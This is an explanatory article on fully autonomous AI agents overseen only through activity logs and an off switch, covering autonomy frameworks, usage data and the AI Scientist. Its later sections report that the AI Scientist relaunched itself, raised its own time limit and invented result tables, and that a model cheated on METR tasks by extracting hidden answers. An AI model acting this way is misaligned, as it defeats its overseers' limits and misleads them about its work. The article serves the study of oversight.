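# Fully autonomous long-horizon AI agents overseen only through activity logs and an emergency off switch

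## What can the user still do at the highest level of autonomy?

An AI agent is a system that pursues a task by taking actions through software tools, rather than only producing text. An agent asked to book a flight, for example, can open the airline's website, compare fares and buy the ticket. Developers increasingly build agents for long-horizon work, which involves many dependent steps over hours, days or longer. In the most autonomous of these arrangements, a person sets the task and can then only read a log of the agent's actions or switch the agent off.

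The word "agent" has no settled meaning, and *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) traces the disagreement back to the 1970s. OpenAI's definition emphasizes that the system does tasks independently for someone, while Anthropic's emphasizes that the model directs its own steps and tool use. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines an agent more broadly, as a compound software system that has at least one AI model among its parts and takes actions in some environment.

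### Model, harness, tools and log

A language model produces text, and some of that text is requests in an agreed format, for example to run a command or open a web page. The harness, the ordinary software around the model, runs the requested tool and adds the result to the text the model receives next. The model then makes another request, and this loop repeats until the task is finished or something interrupts it. The harness usually also holds the credentials (passwords and access keys), so it limits what the model's requests can reach. The activity log is a chronological record of actions, tool calls, results and sometimes the model's written reasoning.

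Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents*, an engineering post about the company's service for hosting long-running agents, describes how a real system divides these jobs. The engineers first put everything into one container, a sealed-off package of software on a server. When the container failed, the log was lost, and any code the model wrote ran alongside the credentials. They then separated the parts. The harness now adds each event to a log stored outside it, and the model's code runs in a sandbox, a closed computing environment. Credentials for outside services are in a vault that even the harness cannot read, and a go-between program fetches them when a tool call needs them. If the harness crashes, a new one reads the log and continues from the last event.

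So an agent is several programs, possibly on several machines, and "switching it off" could mean stopping any of them.

### Five roles for the user

Feng and colleagues sort agents by the role that remains for the user: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. They illustrate these roles with a single example in which only the user's role changes. The agent has a model that can work a computer screen and tools for browsing the web, running code and writing documents, and it shares a computer with its user. The user wants to understand how generative AI has affected the US economy since ChatGPT came out in 2022.

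| Level | The user's role | How the work on the economy gets done |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user plans, searches and reads. The agent suggests search queries, summarises a document on request and completes lines of code. |
| 2 | Collaborator | User and agent share a plan and split the tasks. The user keeps the data analysis and can take over the agent's part at any time. |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent plans and does most of the work, and consults the user about which literature to follow up. The user can pause it and request changes, but may have no way to take over. |
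| 4 | Approver | The agent shows its plan without seeking comments. It stops for logins, for a missing access key and for a yes or no on the format of the report. |
| 5 | Observer | The agent does everything from the request to the finished report. |

The model and tools are the same in every row, but what happens when the agent gets stuck differs. At Level 2, the agent tells the user that an article is paywalled, and the user decides to skip it. At Level 4, the agent asks the user for the access key to an analysis tool and redesigns the analysis only if the user doesn't have one, whereas at Level 5 it has nobody to ask.

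### Level 5 in full

The Level 5 version of the example starts from the same request. The agent drafts a plan and begins to browse the literature, changing the plan in response to findings and obstacles. It keeps running notes, generates research questions, and revises them after further reading. It downloads datasets from government agencies and earlier economics papers, writes code to analyse them and draw charts, and adds the results to its notes. It then turns the notes into a formal report over several rounds of rewriting and formatting. No person picks a source or rejects a dataset along the way, and Feng and colleagues concede that simple errors can compound over many steps when nobody intervenes.

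The paper defines a Level 5 agent as one that "does not require, and comes with no means for, user involvement". The agent plans and carries out tasks over long periods and makes all the decisions. When it meets a blocker, it keeps trying solutions until one works, or changes its approach to avoid the blocker. Users can monitor it through activity logs, but they "cannot provide input nor change the trajectory of agent activity". Their only control is an emergency off switch, often called a kill switch, which ends all of the agent's activity. The paper's examples are Voyager, an agent that plays the video game Minecraft, and the AI Scientist, a system for automated machine-learning research.

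In this definition, "does not require" and "comes with no means for" are separate conditions. Many agents can finish a job alone but still accept a message halfway through, so they are not at Level 5.

In the table summarizing their framework, Feng and colleagues list the off switch as the one control that a Level 5 agent must have. The user can also read the activity log, but an agent still meets the definition if nobody ever does.

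The off switch only lets the user end the run. If the user sees in the third hour that the agent has chosen a poor dataset, they cannot tell it to choose another. They can either let it continue on bad data or stop it and start again with a better-worded request. Restarting is a limited way to steer the agent, but each correction requires a whole new run, so most people would probably let small faults go.

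The part about blockers seems the most important for safety. The definition doesn't distinguish between accidental obstacles, such as a broken link, and deliberate ones, such as a login screen. At Level 4, a human decides what to do at the login screen, whereas a Level 5 agent treats it as another obstacle to solve or avoid.

### Why Level 4 is different

A Level 4 agent might also work for hours without contacting the user, but it stops for approval before any action the user has listed as needing it. Suppose the economics report needs a dataset that costs $4,000, and the user has put payments on that list. The Level 4 agent waits for the user's answer before it pays. The Level 5 agent buys the dataset without waiting and the purchase appears in the log, so a user who reads the entry can prevent only the next purchase. The log might show the agent's plan to buy beforehand, and a user who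 was reading at that moment could stop the purchase, but only by reaching the off switch before the agent pays.

Safin and Balta (2026), in *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, describe a checkpoint as a fixed pause at a step the designer chose in advance, which takes effect however good or confident the agent's output is. Adding a checkpoint moves the agent towards Level 4 at that step, and removing one moves it towards Level 5, so one agent can be at Level 4 for payments and Level 5 for everything else. Autonomy can also vary between modes of a single product. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 30 widely used agents, found that ordinary chat sits at Level 1 while a "deep research" mode in the same product can run anywhere from Level 3 to Level 5.

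Feng and colleagues acknowledge that approval has its own weaknesses. Users who approve things all day stop reading what they approve. Unless the user has listed the risky actions beforehand, the agent has to recognise which ones are consequential, and it may get that wrong. Feng and colleagues also question their own scale by pointing out that a Level 4 agent that can earn money for itself after one click from its user is about as risky as a Level 5 agent that can do so with no click. This is correct, but Level 5 gives even a careful user no chance to say no before the harm, whereas Level 4 does, though a careless user will waste it.

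### Autonomy, capability and agency

Feng and colleagues define autonomy as the extent to which the developer designed an agent to operate without its user, and they distinguish it from capability, which is how well the agent performs. A very capable agent has low autonomy if it must consult its user before every action, and a mediocre one can run alone if the task is simple enough. On this view, the developer chooses how autonomous an agent is, and could choose differently without changing the model.

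Their proposed test for autonomy covers only the first half of the Level 5 definition, that the agent does not *require* its user. They would first run an agent on test tasks with no user present, then add more and more help until it reaches a set pass mark. An agent that passes without help would count as Level 5, even if it had a pause button and a message box that happened not to be needed.

Agency is a third property. In philosophy it roughly means the capacity to act intentionally, but for software it depends in practice on what the agent's tools let it do. Safin and Balta rate agency on its own five-level scale. The lowest level is a model that can only reason about the text it is given. The next three are agents with safe local tools, agents that can read outside sources, and agents that can write drafts and other entries that are easy to undo. The highest level is agents whose actions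 are hard to undo, such as payments and final submissions. Safin and Balta point out that whether an action can be undone depends on the action itself and not on who authorised it.

One of Safin and Balta's examples is an agent that scans new legislation around the clock and posts summaries to an internal dashboard. It has a lot of autonomy but hardly any power to do damage, because it cannot change any official record. Another agent carries out every step of a procurement process and writes to the authoritative records as it goes. A user with only a log and an off switch can stop either agent, but the switch does not take back a contract that the second agent has already filed. Safin and Balta conclude that autonomy and the power to do damage have to be set together, so the fewer chances people have to correct an agent, the less its tools should let it do.

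### Two hard cases

Feng and colleagues describe an agent whose only tool is a calculator. It runs continuously in the background of an application, working through large volumes of sums without user supervision. They cite it as a case of low agency and high autonomy, but it is unclear whether it counts as a Level 5 agent.

The calculator is near the top under their general definition of autonomy, since nobody is involved. But it doesn't fit their description of Level 5, because a Level 5 agent plans over long periods and finds its way round obstacles, while a calculator has almost nothing to plan. It may also lack its own off switch, which would give its user less control than a Level 5 user has, but this hardly matters. The level describes what the user can do, so by itself it is a poor guide to danger. Some risk schemes still rely on it alone. Liu, Saxena and Asthana (2026), in *TrustX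 Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)*, borrow the five levels and place any Level 5 agent in the highest of three risk tiers. If an assessor classifies the calculator as Level 5, it lands in the same tier as the procurement agent. This is reasonably cautious, but it does little to show which of the two needs watching.

In the second case, someone other than the user can control the agent. The framework defines the user as whoever issues the initial request. That person may only be able to observe, while the developer who built the agent or the provider whose computers run it can do much more. Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces* describes an arrangement in which the customer defines the task, the tools and the guardrails, and Anthropic runs the agent, with a log of every model call, tool call and result. A company in that position could in principle stop serving the model,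 withdraw the agent's credentials or change the harness, regardless of what controls the customer has. Level 5 therefore describes only the user's control over the agent and leaves open how much control anyone else has.

A provider's ability to step in offers little reassurance, because the provider may not know what the task is or what a normal run looks like. Staufer and colleagues give the example of HubSpot's Breeze, which businesses use to build their own agents. The platform cannot foresee every way a business will use its agent, and the business cannot inspect how the underlying model behaves. *From Tool to Agent* (2026), a study of workers' needs, adds that the person who deals with an agent at work is not always the one who chose its autonomy level or who answers for the consequences.

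Feng and colleagues also allow the user to be an AI. When one agent hands a task to a second, the first agent is the user, and the observer with the off switch is software. Staufer and colleagues found business agents that start work without any request, when an email arrives or a database changes. An employee may have configured such an agent weeks earlier, choosing whether each step needed approval. Once the agent is running without approvals, someone has to decide separately who reads the log and who has access to the off switch.

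### "Fully autonomous" on another scale

*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025), the best-known argument against such agents, uses a different scale, which ranks agents by how much of the program the model controls. At the lowest level, the model's output has no effect on what the program does next. At successive levels above that, the model chooses between branches, picks tools and their inputs, and decides whether the program should continue. At the highest level, it creates and executes new code. The paper calls only this last kind a "fully autonomous agent", and its text narrows the definition to code that goes beyond predefined constraints.

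The same system can rank differently on the two scales. An agent that writes and runs any code it chooses, but needs its user's approval before it sends anything out, could be fully autonomous on Mitchell and colleagues' scale but is at Level 4 on Feng and colleagues' scale. The unattended calculator is the opposite case, because it writes no code and nobody is involved in its work. Some people who adopt the five levels also change the top one. In Safin and Balta's version, the Level 5 observer "monitors and can intervene", and is not limited to a single switch. A user who could pause the agent and redirect it would fit their Level 5 but not the original definition.

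## Why run an agent this way, and how common is it?

Feng and colleagues think the risks of Level 5 may outweigh its benefits in most cases. They suggest that a developer could still justify it when a person's involvement would make the result worse, or when the agent works in a closed environment where its mistakes cannot affect anything outside. For many users, another reason to leave an agent alone is that approving its actions takes time.

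### The case for leaving the agent alone

Intervention can do harm when the material is too complex for the user to understand. Suppose an agent is building a statistical model with thousands of interacting variables, and the user tells it to drop one that looks irrelevant but isn't. The agent working alone would have kept it. Feng and colleagues claim only that "it may be possible to demonstrate" such cases, and they cite no experiment. A convincing experiment would give the same agent the same tasks with and without a person who can intervene, and score the results without relying on that person's judgement, for example with hidden tests or a program that checks proofs.

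Some weaker evidence comes from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of how people use the company's models as agents. Between August and December 2025, the success rate of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, doubled on the hardest tasks its staff gave it, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. But the agent was also improving, which could explain both changes, so the figures don't show that the interventions were doing harm.

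The complexity used to justify Level 5 also weakens its two remaining safeguards, the activity log and the off switch. A user who doesn't understand the work well enough to help probably can't tell from the log that the agent has gone wrong, and so won't know to switch it off, unless the problem is obvious, like runaway spending.

Approving 500 actions at twenty seconds each takes nearly three hours, and people who approve that many tend to stop reading them. Anthropic found some form of human involvement in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks, but only 67% on complex ones. This suggests that people give up on step-by-step approval when there are many steps. It doesn't show that giving up is safe, because Anthropic measured how often people were involved, not how many harmful actions they prevented.

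Showing that a closed environment can contain an agent requires testing whether the agent can get out. Engineers can run such tests in advance, but Staufer and colleagues found documentation of sandboxing or similar isolation for only 9 of the 30 products they examined.

### The case against building fully autonomous agents

Mitchell and colleagues argue that nobody should develop fully autonomous agents, and that agents under partial human control offer a better balance of risk and benefit. For each of 14 values, such as accuracy, privacy and safety, they considered how the benefits and risks change as the model controls more of the program.

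The central premise of Mitchell and colleagues is that risk grows as people give up control. Actions that are harmless one at a time can combine into something harmful, and an agent with access to private data can spread a leak further. One reply is that high autonomy often doesn't mean high risk in practice. When Anthropic had Claude rate nearly a million tool calls from 1 to 10 for autonomy and risk, routine monitoring of system health scored 8.0 for autonomy and only 1.1 for risk, while retrieving patients' medical records scored 3.2 for autonomy and 4.4 for risk. However, people may choose safe tasks for their most autonomous agents, so Mitchell and colleagues could still be right that any given task becomes riskier when nobody supervises it.

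They also argue that an agent able to write and run new code is especially dangerous. At the lower levels of autonomy they describe, developers control the code the agent can use and can, for example, block communication with outsiders. An agent that writes its own code might create a security hole that no developer foresaw. This is a good reason to restrict what the code can reach, but not enough to justify banning the agent. If the code runs in a sandbox with no credentials, it has to escape the sandbox before it can do much damage.

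Mitchell and colleagues say they found "no clear benefit" of full autonomy to set against these harms. Yet in their own analysis, assistance and efficiency improve with autonomy, at least when the system is accurate. They could answer that a partly supervised agent already provides most of those gains. They also consider the view that artificial general intelligence would be fully autonomous and could help with problems such as climate change and hunger, and they reply that people should keep some control even then. The missing experiment on intervention would show whether removing the last of the user's control adds any benefit.

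Their last premise is that people catch errors that automated systems miss. They cite a false alarm in 1980, when computers reported over 2,000 Soviet missiles heading for North America. Bomber crews rushed to their stations, then people compared different warning systems and discovered the mistake. The example supports human judgement, but the people who caught the error had independent information and could act on it before anyone launched a weapon. A Level 5 user may have only the log of the agent they are checking.

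### How errors add up

Both sides accept that small errors accumulate over a long task. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and the steps are independent, the chance that every step succeeds falls to about 50% after 69 steps and about 37% after 100.

An agent can often notice a failed command and try again, but this calculation treats every error as final. To account for repairs, let *e* be the chance of an error at each step, *c* the share of errors that the agent catches and repairs before they matter, and *n* the number of steps. The chance of success is (1 − *e*(1 − *c*))ⁿ, which gives the following values when *e* is 1%.

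| Errors caught and repaired | 100 steps succeed | 1,000 steps succeed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37% | 0.004% |
| Half | 61% | 0.7% |
| 9 in 10 | 90% | 37% |
| 99 in 100 | 99% | 90% |

Catching nine errors in ten lets the agent complete ten times as many steps with the same chance of success. But if it also breaks one correct step in every 200 by trying to fix it, its chance of completing 100 steps falls from 90% to about 55%.

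The weakest assumption here is that failures are independent. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, reports an example in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, its running record of results. On tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, an agent using OpenAI's GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third and had mixed results on the rest. METR normally runs each task six times. If every run had an even chance of success, only about 3% of tasks would end in six successes or six failures. So failure seems to depend heavily on the task, and an agent that has misunderstood a task will probably misunderstand it again when it checks its own work.

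Some errors also can't be undone. Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of tool calls were irreversible actions, such as sending an email to a customer. At that rate, a run of 1,000 calls would include about eight of these actions, although they are probably common in some jobs and absent from others.

### Eleven days of porting Bun

A large software project from May 2026 shows how much agents can achieve by correcting their own work, and how much help they had. Bun is a program for running JavaScript code, and Anthropic has owned it since December 2025. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes using Claude to translate Bun's 535,496 lines of code from the programming language Zig into Rust. The work ran continuously for 11 days, with about 64 copies of Claude active at the peak.

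One copy wrote each piece of code. At least two others, which saw the change but none of the writer's reasoning, looked for errors, and another made the fixes. Two days after the first run on the project's build servers, the number of failing test files had fallen from 972 to 23. The whole test suite eventually passed on every platform, though the translation still introduced 19 known regressions (things that used to work and no longer did), which the team has since fixed. Sumner puts the computing cost at about $165,000 and guesses that three engineers would have needed a year.

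Sumner spent most of the 11 days reading the outputs and having Claude change the process when he saw a problem, so this wasn't a Level 5 run. About two minutes into the main translation, the copies began interfering with one another's unfinished work by using commands that set aside or discard changes. He banned the commands and resumed, whereas a Level 5 user would have had to restart. Bun also had a test suite with over a million checks, written in a third language so that it still worked after the translation, and most jobs have nothing like it. The account comes from an Anthropic employee who used an unreleased model and is describing a project that succeeded.

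### How much supervision agents get

In the 2025 AI Agent Index, a product's autonomy depends largely on its type. Staufer and colleagues put chat assistants mostly at Levels 1 to 3 and browser agents, which operate websites for the user, at Levels 4 to 5. Two of the five browser agents, Perplexity's Comet and Browser Use, gave users no way to get involved once a task had begun. Business platforms are at Levels 1 to 2 while an employee designs the agent, but often at Levels 3 to 5 once the agent is running.

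The safeguards are less consistent. Twenty of the 30 products document a way to pause or stop the agent. Four products run autonomously with no documented stop option: Alibaba MobileAgent, HubSpot Breeze, IBM watsonx and n8n. According to the documentation, their users have less control than the definition of Level 5 requires. Some business platforms only let the customer stop all agents at once or withdraw the deployment. Ten products provide detailed records of actions with visible reasoning, while 12 offer no usage monitoring or only a notice when the user reaches a usage limit. Staufer and colleagues relied on public information up to 31 December 2025 and didn't test the products, so some may have undocumented controls.

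In Anthropic's usage data, new users of Claude Code turn on full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions of experience do so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn runs from when the agent starts work until it finishes, asks something or is interrupted. Experienced users seem to have replaced approving actions in advance with watching and stepping in, although the default settings, which require approval, may account for part of the change. Anthropic concludes that requiring approval for every action would add friction without necessarily making agents safer.

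That is an argument for fewer approvals, but it gives little support to Level 5. People most often interrupted Claude Code to supply missing technical context or a correction (32% of interruptions), and it stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it. Level 5 rules out both these interruptions and the agent's requests for clarification. Anthropic recommends that developers give users simple ways to redirect an agent.

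Long unattended stretches were rare in this data. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. Only the longest one in a thousand turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then shortened somewhat. Among customers who build their own agents on Anthropic's models, 73% of tool calls appeared to have a person involved. The true share is probably lower, because Claude classified the calls and sometimes mislabeled them as involving a person.

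The Russian article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports more recent figures from OpenAI. By mid-October 2026, more than two thirds of the company's researchers were running at least four agents at once, and over 10% were running at least 16. Nobody can follow 16 agents step by step, so those researchers must leave most of them alone most of the time. The agents independently completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Their success rate ranged from 79% for monitoring model training to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

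According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), Anthropic staff told METR that their research was still advancing mainly with AI assistance that autumn, not through fully autonomous contributions. But METR saw signs that autonomous work would soon matter more.

### What a time horizon measures

People often cite METR's time horizons as a sign of how long an agent can work alone. METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). To calculate it, METR times human experts on a set of software tasks, has the model attempt the same tasks, and fits a curve relating the model's success to the experts' times. The 50% time horizon is the task length, measured in expert time, at which the curve predicts the model will succeed half the time.

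OpenAI's o3 had a time horizon of around 110 minutes, GPT-5 about 2 hours 17 minutes and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 nearly five hours. In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it was then using. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) was METR's next update, published in November. It added much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some abilities were still growing exponentially, but models did worse where the work required judgement. When asked to design new evaluations, they produced none that METR's staff considered useful.

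In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam uses internal data from OpenAI and Google to argue that the horizons greatly overstate what agents can do in real research, where tasks are messier and success is harder to define. The gap he describes is plausible, and METR also found that agents do worse on messier tasks. But OpenAI cautions that its researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate as the models improved, so its success rates are an imperfect measure of progress.

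Even an accurate horizon wouldn't show that an agent can safely run unwatched. METR states that the figure measures task difficulty, not how long an agent can act autonomously. A 50% chance of success is also far below what most unattended work needs. If failures came at a constant rate, a model with a 16-hour horizon would be 99% reliable only on tasks of up to about 14 minutes. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because that would require many more tasks, most of them very short.

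The score also doesn't measure how much harm a failure does, so a deleted database counts the same as an unfinished program. Some successes are also suspect because the model may have cheated. METR (2026) reported that its measurement of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it treated cheating. It detected cheating more often in this model than in any other public model it had tested with the same harness. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

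## What happened when the AI Scientist did research on its own?

The AI Scientist takes a topic in machine learning and produces finished research papers. It is one of Feng and colleagues' two examples of a Level 5 agent. Sakana AI, a Tokyo company, built it with researchers at the University of Oxford and the University of British Columbia. The public record is unusually good because the developers released the code, papers and run logs, and described several things the system did that nobody had asked for.

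### The 2024 version

Lu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *The AI Scientist*, presented the first version. A person has to write a template for it, which is a small working experiment, such as code that trains a tiny language model on Shakespeare. The person also supplies one or two sample ideas. The system then goes through five steps without waiting for anyone:

1. A language model proposes about 50 ideas, each with an experimental plan and the model's own scores for interest, novelty and feasibility.
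2. It searches Semantic Scholar, a database of academic papers, and drops ideas that are too close to published work.
3. For each remaining idea, a coding assistant called Aider edits the template and the system runs the experiment. If the code crashes or runs out of time, Aider receives the error message and tries to fix the code, up to four times. After each experiment it writes notes in a kind of lab journal and plans the next one, for up to five rounds.
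4. Aider writes the paper section by section from the notes and charts, adds citations and corrects formatting errors.
5. An automated reviewer, built on OpenAI's GPT-4o, scores the paper using the guidelines of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference.

Fifty ideas took about 12 hours on eight high-end graphics chips. Lu and colleagues tried four language models on three templates. One template was about diffusion models, which generate data by removing noise, and another was about small language models. The third was about "grokking", in which a network suddenly starts to generalise long after it has memorised its training data. Adding up their results for the three templates gives these totals:

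| Model | Ideas | Experiments finished | Papers completed | Cost per paper | Average review scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 154 | 83 | 83 (54%) | $9 | 3.4 to 4.1 |
| GPT-4o | 154 | 69 | 45 (29%) | $20 | 2.9 to 3.7 |
| DeepSeek Coder | 154 | 93 | 90 (58%) | $0.33 | 3.1 to 3.3 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 154 | 72 | 72 (47%) | $5 | 2.0 to 2.3 |

Claude and GPT-4o wrote the best papers. Across the two models, a paper cost about $13 on average, which fits the $10 to $15 that Lu and colleagues report. A paper counted as completed if the system produced a readable document. GPT-4o failed to complete 24 papers after its experiments had worked, largely because it struggled with LaTeX, the formatting language. DeepSeek Coder completed the most papers, but they often lacked sections or results.

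Human reviewers give the average accepted NeurIPS paper a score of about 6. Only one group of papers, those Claude wrote on diffusion, included any that reached 6 from the automated reviewer. On 500 past conference submissions, the automated reviewer was about as accurate as human reviewers (65% against 66%), after adjusting for there being more rejected papers than accepted ones. But it accepted 31% of the papers the conference had rejected, while human reviewers in a similar test accepted 17%.

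### Version 2 and the workshop paper

*The AI Scientist-v2* (2025) writes its own starting code, so it no longer needs a human-written template. Its developers had found that the first version's experiments were often short-sighted because it worked through one plan in order. Version 2 explores a tree of variations, several at a time, and tries to repair those that crash and improve those that work.

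A program called the experiment manager runs this search in four stages. The system gets a basic prototype running, tunes its settings, carries out the main experiments, and then removes parts one at a time to see which matter (an ablation study). At the end of each stage, a language model picks the best variation to continue from. A model that can read images also criticises the charts, which the first version of the system could not read. Producing a whole paper takes from several hours to over 15 hours.

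*Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, *Nature*, March 2026) describes both versions and a test with human reviewers. With the organisers' permission, the team submitted three papers by version 2 to a workshop on disappointing results in deep learning at ICLR 2025, another leading conference. The reviewers knew that some submissions came from an AI but not which ones. One paper received scores of 6, 7 and 6, above the average acceptance threshold. The team withdrew it, as agreed beforehand, but the organisers said they would very probably have accepted it otherwise. According to Sakana AI, it scored higher than 55% of the human-written papers.

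The other two papers did not meet the workshop's standard for acceptance, even though it accepted 70% of submissions. The team's own researchers judged that none of the three papers was good enough for the main conference, which accepted 32%.

People also chose which papers to submit. At each stage, the team picked promising outputs, checking that the ideas suited the workshop, the code did what the ideas required and the formatting was correct. Lu and colleagues argue that without this filtering the system would still have produced the same three papers, along with others, at a higher total cost. This is true, but the result then shows only that the system can produce such papers, not how often it does.

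One acceptance is also a noisy signal. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in which two NeurIPS committees judged the same papers. About half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the conference had repeated the review.

The *Nature* paper's evidence on model strength covers more papers. When the team used newer language models, from GPT-4 to 2025 models such as Gemini 2.5, the automated reviewer's scores rose, and a model's release date accounted for about half of the variation. Running more experiments per paper also raised the scores. But the team had rebuilt the reviewer on a newer model, and the new version accepted about half of the 2025 conference papers that human reviewers had rejected. Leniency alone wouldn't produce an upward trend, but when a reviewer misses serious flaws, higher scores may partly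 reflect better writing.

### A runaway script, a full disk and a longer time limit

Lu and colleagues (2024) describe several things that went wrong during runs. They don't report how quickly anyone noticed, but the order of events limits what a log reader could have seen.

In one run, the system edited its experiment file to include a command that launched the system again. Each launch led to another, and the number of Python processes grew out of control until someone had to intervene by hand. A log of code changes would have shown the edit just before the file first ran, but the system runs new code without waiting for approval, so a reader would have had very little time to act. After that, the clearest sign was the number of processes, which the computer's monitoring tools display but an agent's log might not. An off switch would have helped if it also ended all the copies.

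*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) is a collection of surprising AI behaviour that shares two authors with the AI Scientist papers. Its account is slightly different: the script called itself endlessly and crashed. It also says the system ran in a "controlled sandbox", whereas the 2024 paper describes "minimal direct sandboxing". Either way, the sandbox evidently didn't cap the number of processes.

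In another run, the system changed its code to save a checkpoint, a copy of the model being trained, after every update, and used nearly a terabyte of storage. This problem would have been harder to spot, because saving checkpoints is normal and sensible. A reader would have had to multiply the size of each file by the number of updates. A 10-megabyte model saved 100,000 times, for example, fills a terabyte. Switching the system off would have prevented further files but left the existing ones on the disk. A storage limit would have contained the problem even if nobody was watching. Lu and colleagues recommend one, along with containers and restricted internet access.

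The attempts to extend a time limit would have been the easiest to spot. The developers allowed two hours for each experiment, and when some ran over, the system tried to raise the limit instead of making its code faster. Dharna and colleagues reproduce an edit that raises the limit from two hours to four. In a log, the edit would appear soon after the timeout. The developers told them that such attempts were easy to spot and patch at the agents' current level of ability.

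The harness passed timeouts to Aider as errors to fix, and raising the limit is one way to fix a timeout. This is a simpler explanation for the edit than an attempt to escape control. The developers had also forgotten to create a results folder in the grokking template, and the AI Scientist found and fixed this in every run that produced a paper. Both edits remove an obstacle, but a log reader would need to know already that people had set the time limit on purpose, because the edits themselves don't show it.

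The off switch was also a poor way to fix one bad edit to the time limit, because pressing it would have ended the whole run.

### False results that looked like success

An early version of the writing instructions told the system to always include confidence intervals and ablation studies. When it hadn't run the ablations, it sometimes invented an entire table of results. Lu and colleagues say this was rare, and they fixed it by telling the system to include only results it had directly observed. The system also often made up details it hadn't been given. One paper named the wrong graphics chips, although the system had no way of knowing which chips it was using.

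The system invented a table of results for an experiment it never ran. It did this during the write-up, when the run was nearly over, so a log reader would have seen nothing unusual while the experiments were running. Stopping the system at that stage would have saved a little computing time, but the user would first have needed to know that the table was false.

The log would have been more useful afterwards, when anyone could have compared the table with the record of experiments and found that the table left some out. Lu and colleagues checked one paper about diffusion models this way, and its main figures matched the logs exactly. But the same paper described a change from 0.090 to 0.093 as a 3.3% improvement, on a measure where lower is better. A person still had to notice this error, because the numbers themselves matched the log.

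A few of the system's ideas for language models produced misleadingly good scores because they leaked information from later in the text, giving the model partial access to the words it was supposed to predict. A log would accurately record the code, the run and the better score, but only a reader who understood the code would realise that the score was invalid. Unlike a runaway process, a false success gives the user a reason to leave the system running instead of pressing the off switch.

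*Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist for Autonomous Research* (Beel, Kan and Baumgart, 2025) provides the best independent evidence on how often this happens. The researchers used the first version of the AI Scientist, with GPT-4o, to study how to save energy in software that recommends films. Five of the 12 experiments failed because of coding errors, and the system often cycled through faulty versions of the same code. Those failures would be obvious in a log. The other seven all led to papers, four of which contained wrong or invented numbers.

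One of those experiments was meant to compare four settings of a testing method, from 2 to 5. The system used only 2 and didn't rerun the standard method for comparison. The new method then appeared to give better results than the standard one, which Beel and colleagues say is impossible by design because the new method can only save energy. To catch the mistake in the log, a reader would have had to remember the plan and notice that three of the four settings never appeared.

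The system's own checks did little to help. Its novelty check approved all 12 ideas, including some that were already well known. Its automated reviewer recommended rejecting all seven papers but missed the most serious errors in them. The reviewer also rejected nine of ten human-written papers, including four of the five that human reviewers had accepted, so users could learn little from a rejection. This was a small study with one template and one dataset, and stronger models would probably make fewer of these mistakes.

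The AI Scientist's bad papers could still contain good ideas. In one, it proposed studying grokking by measuring how far a network's description can be compressed. The paper had an invented chart and no related-work section, and Lu and colleagues thought it was poorly executed. Months later, human researchers independently published what Dharna and colleagues call effectively the same idea, in more depth and with better execution. Lu and colleagues advise treating the system's papers as hints for people to follow up.

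### Was it really a Level 5 agent?

The AI Scientist runs without human help from the start of a run to the finished paper, but people did a lot of work before and after. Beel and colleagues spent about 15 hours writing the template and another 10 on sample ideas, checking outputs and refining results, although they had expected to need only a prompt to start it. Each paper took about three and a half hours of human work and cost $6 in language model fees.

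An agent can still count as Level 5 if people prepare its task, since every user has to set the task somehow. But a template fixes many more of the choices than a normal request does. The automated reviewer criticized all seven papers for relying on one small dataset, but they did so because the template contained only that dataset. Version 2 leaves more of these choices to the system, although people still gave it the workshop's theme and a list of example datasets.

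The filtering for the workshop is harder to reconcile with Level 5. Nobody edited the ideas, code or text, so each paper was the system's own work. But people chose which outputs looked promising at each stage, so their role in the project as a whole was closer to the approver's at Level 4 than to the observer's at Level 5.

Stopping the runaway script by hand fits Level 5 if the person only ended the processes. If they also corrected the file and resumed the run, they did more than a Level 5 user can. Lu and colleagues don't say which happened.

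Under the strict definition, the user must also have no other way to get involved. The AI Scientist doesn't meet this condition, because it is open-source software and anyone running it can change its code, as Beel and colleagues did for one of their tests. Many research agents that their makers call fully autonomous probably don't meet it either. *Scientist World* (2026) includes instructions telling an agent that "there is no human in the loop" and that it must not ask for confirmation, but the person at the computer can still step in.

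So the AI Scientist operated like a Level 5 agent during each run, although it wasn't designed as one. The incidents are still good evidence about Level 5 because they all happened during the part of the work that involved no humans.

### Newer research agents

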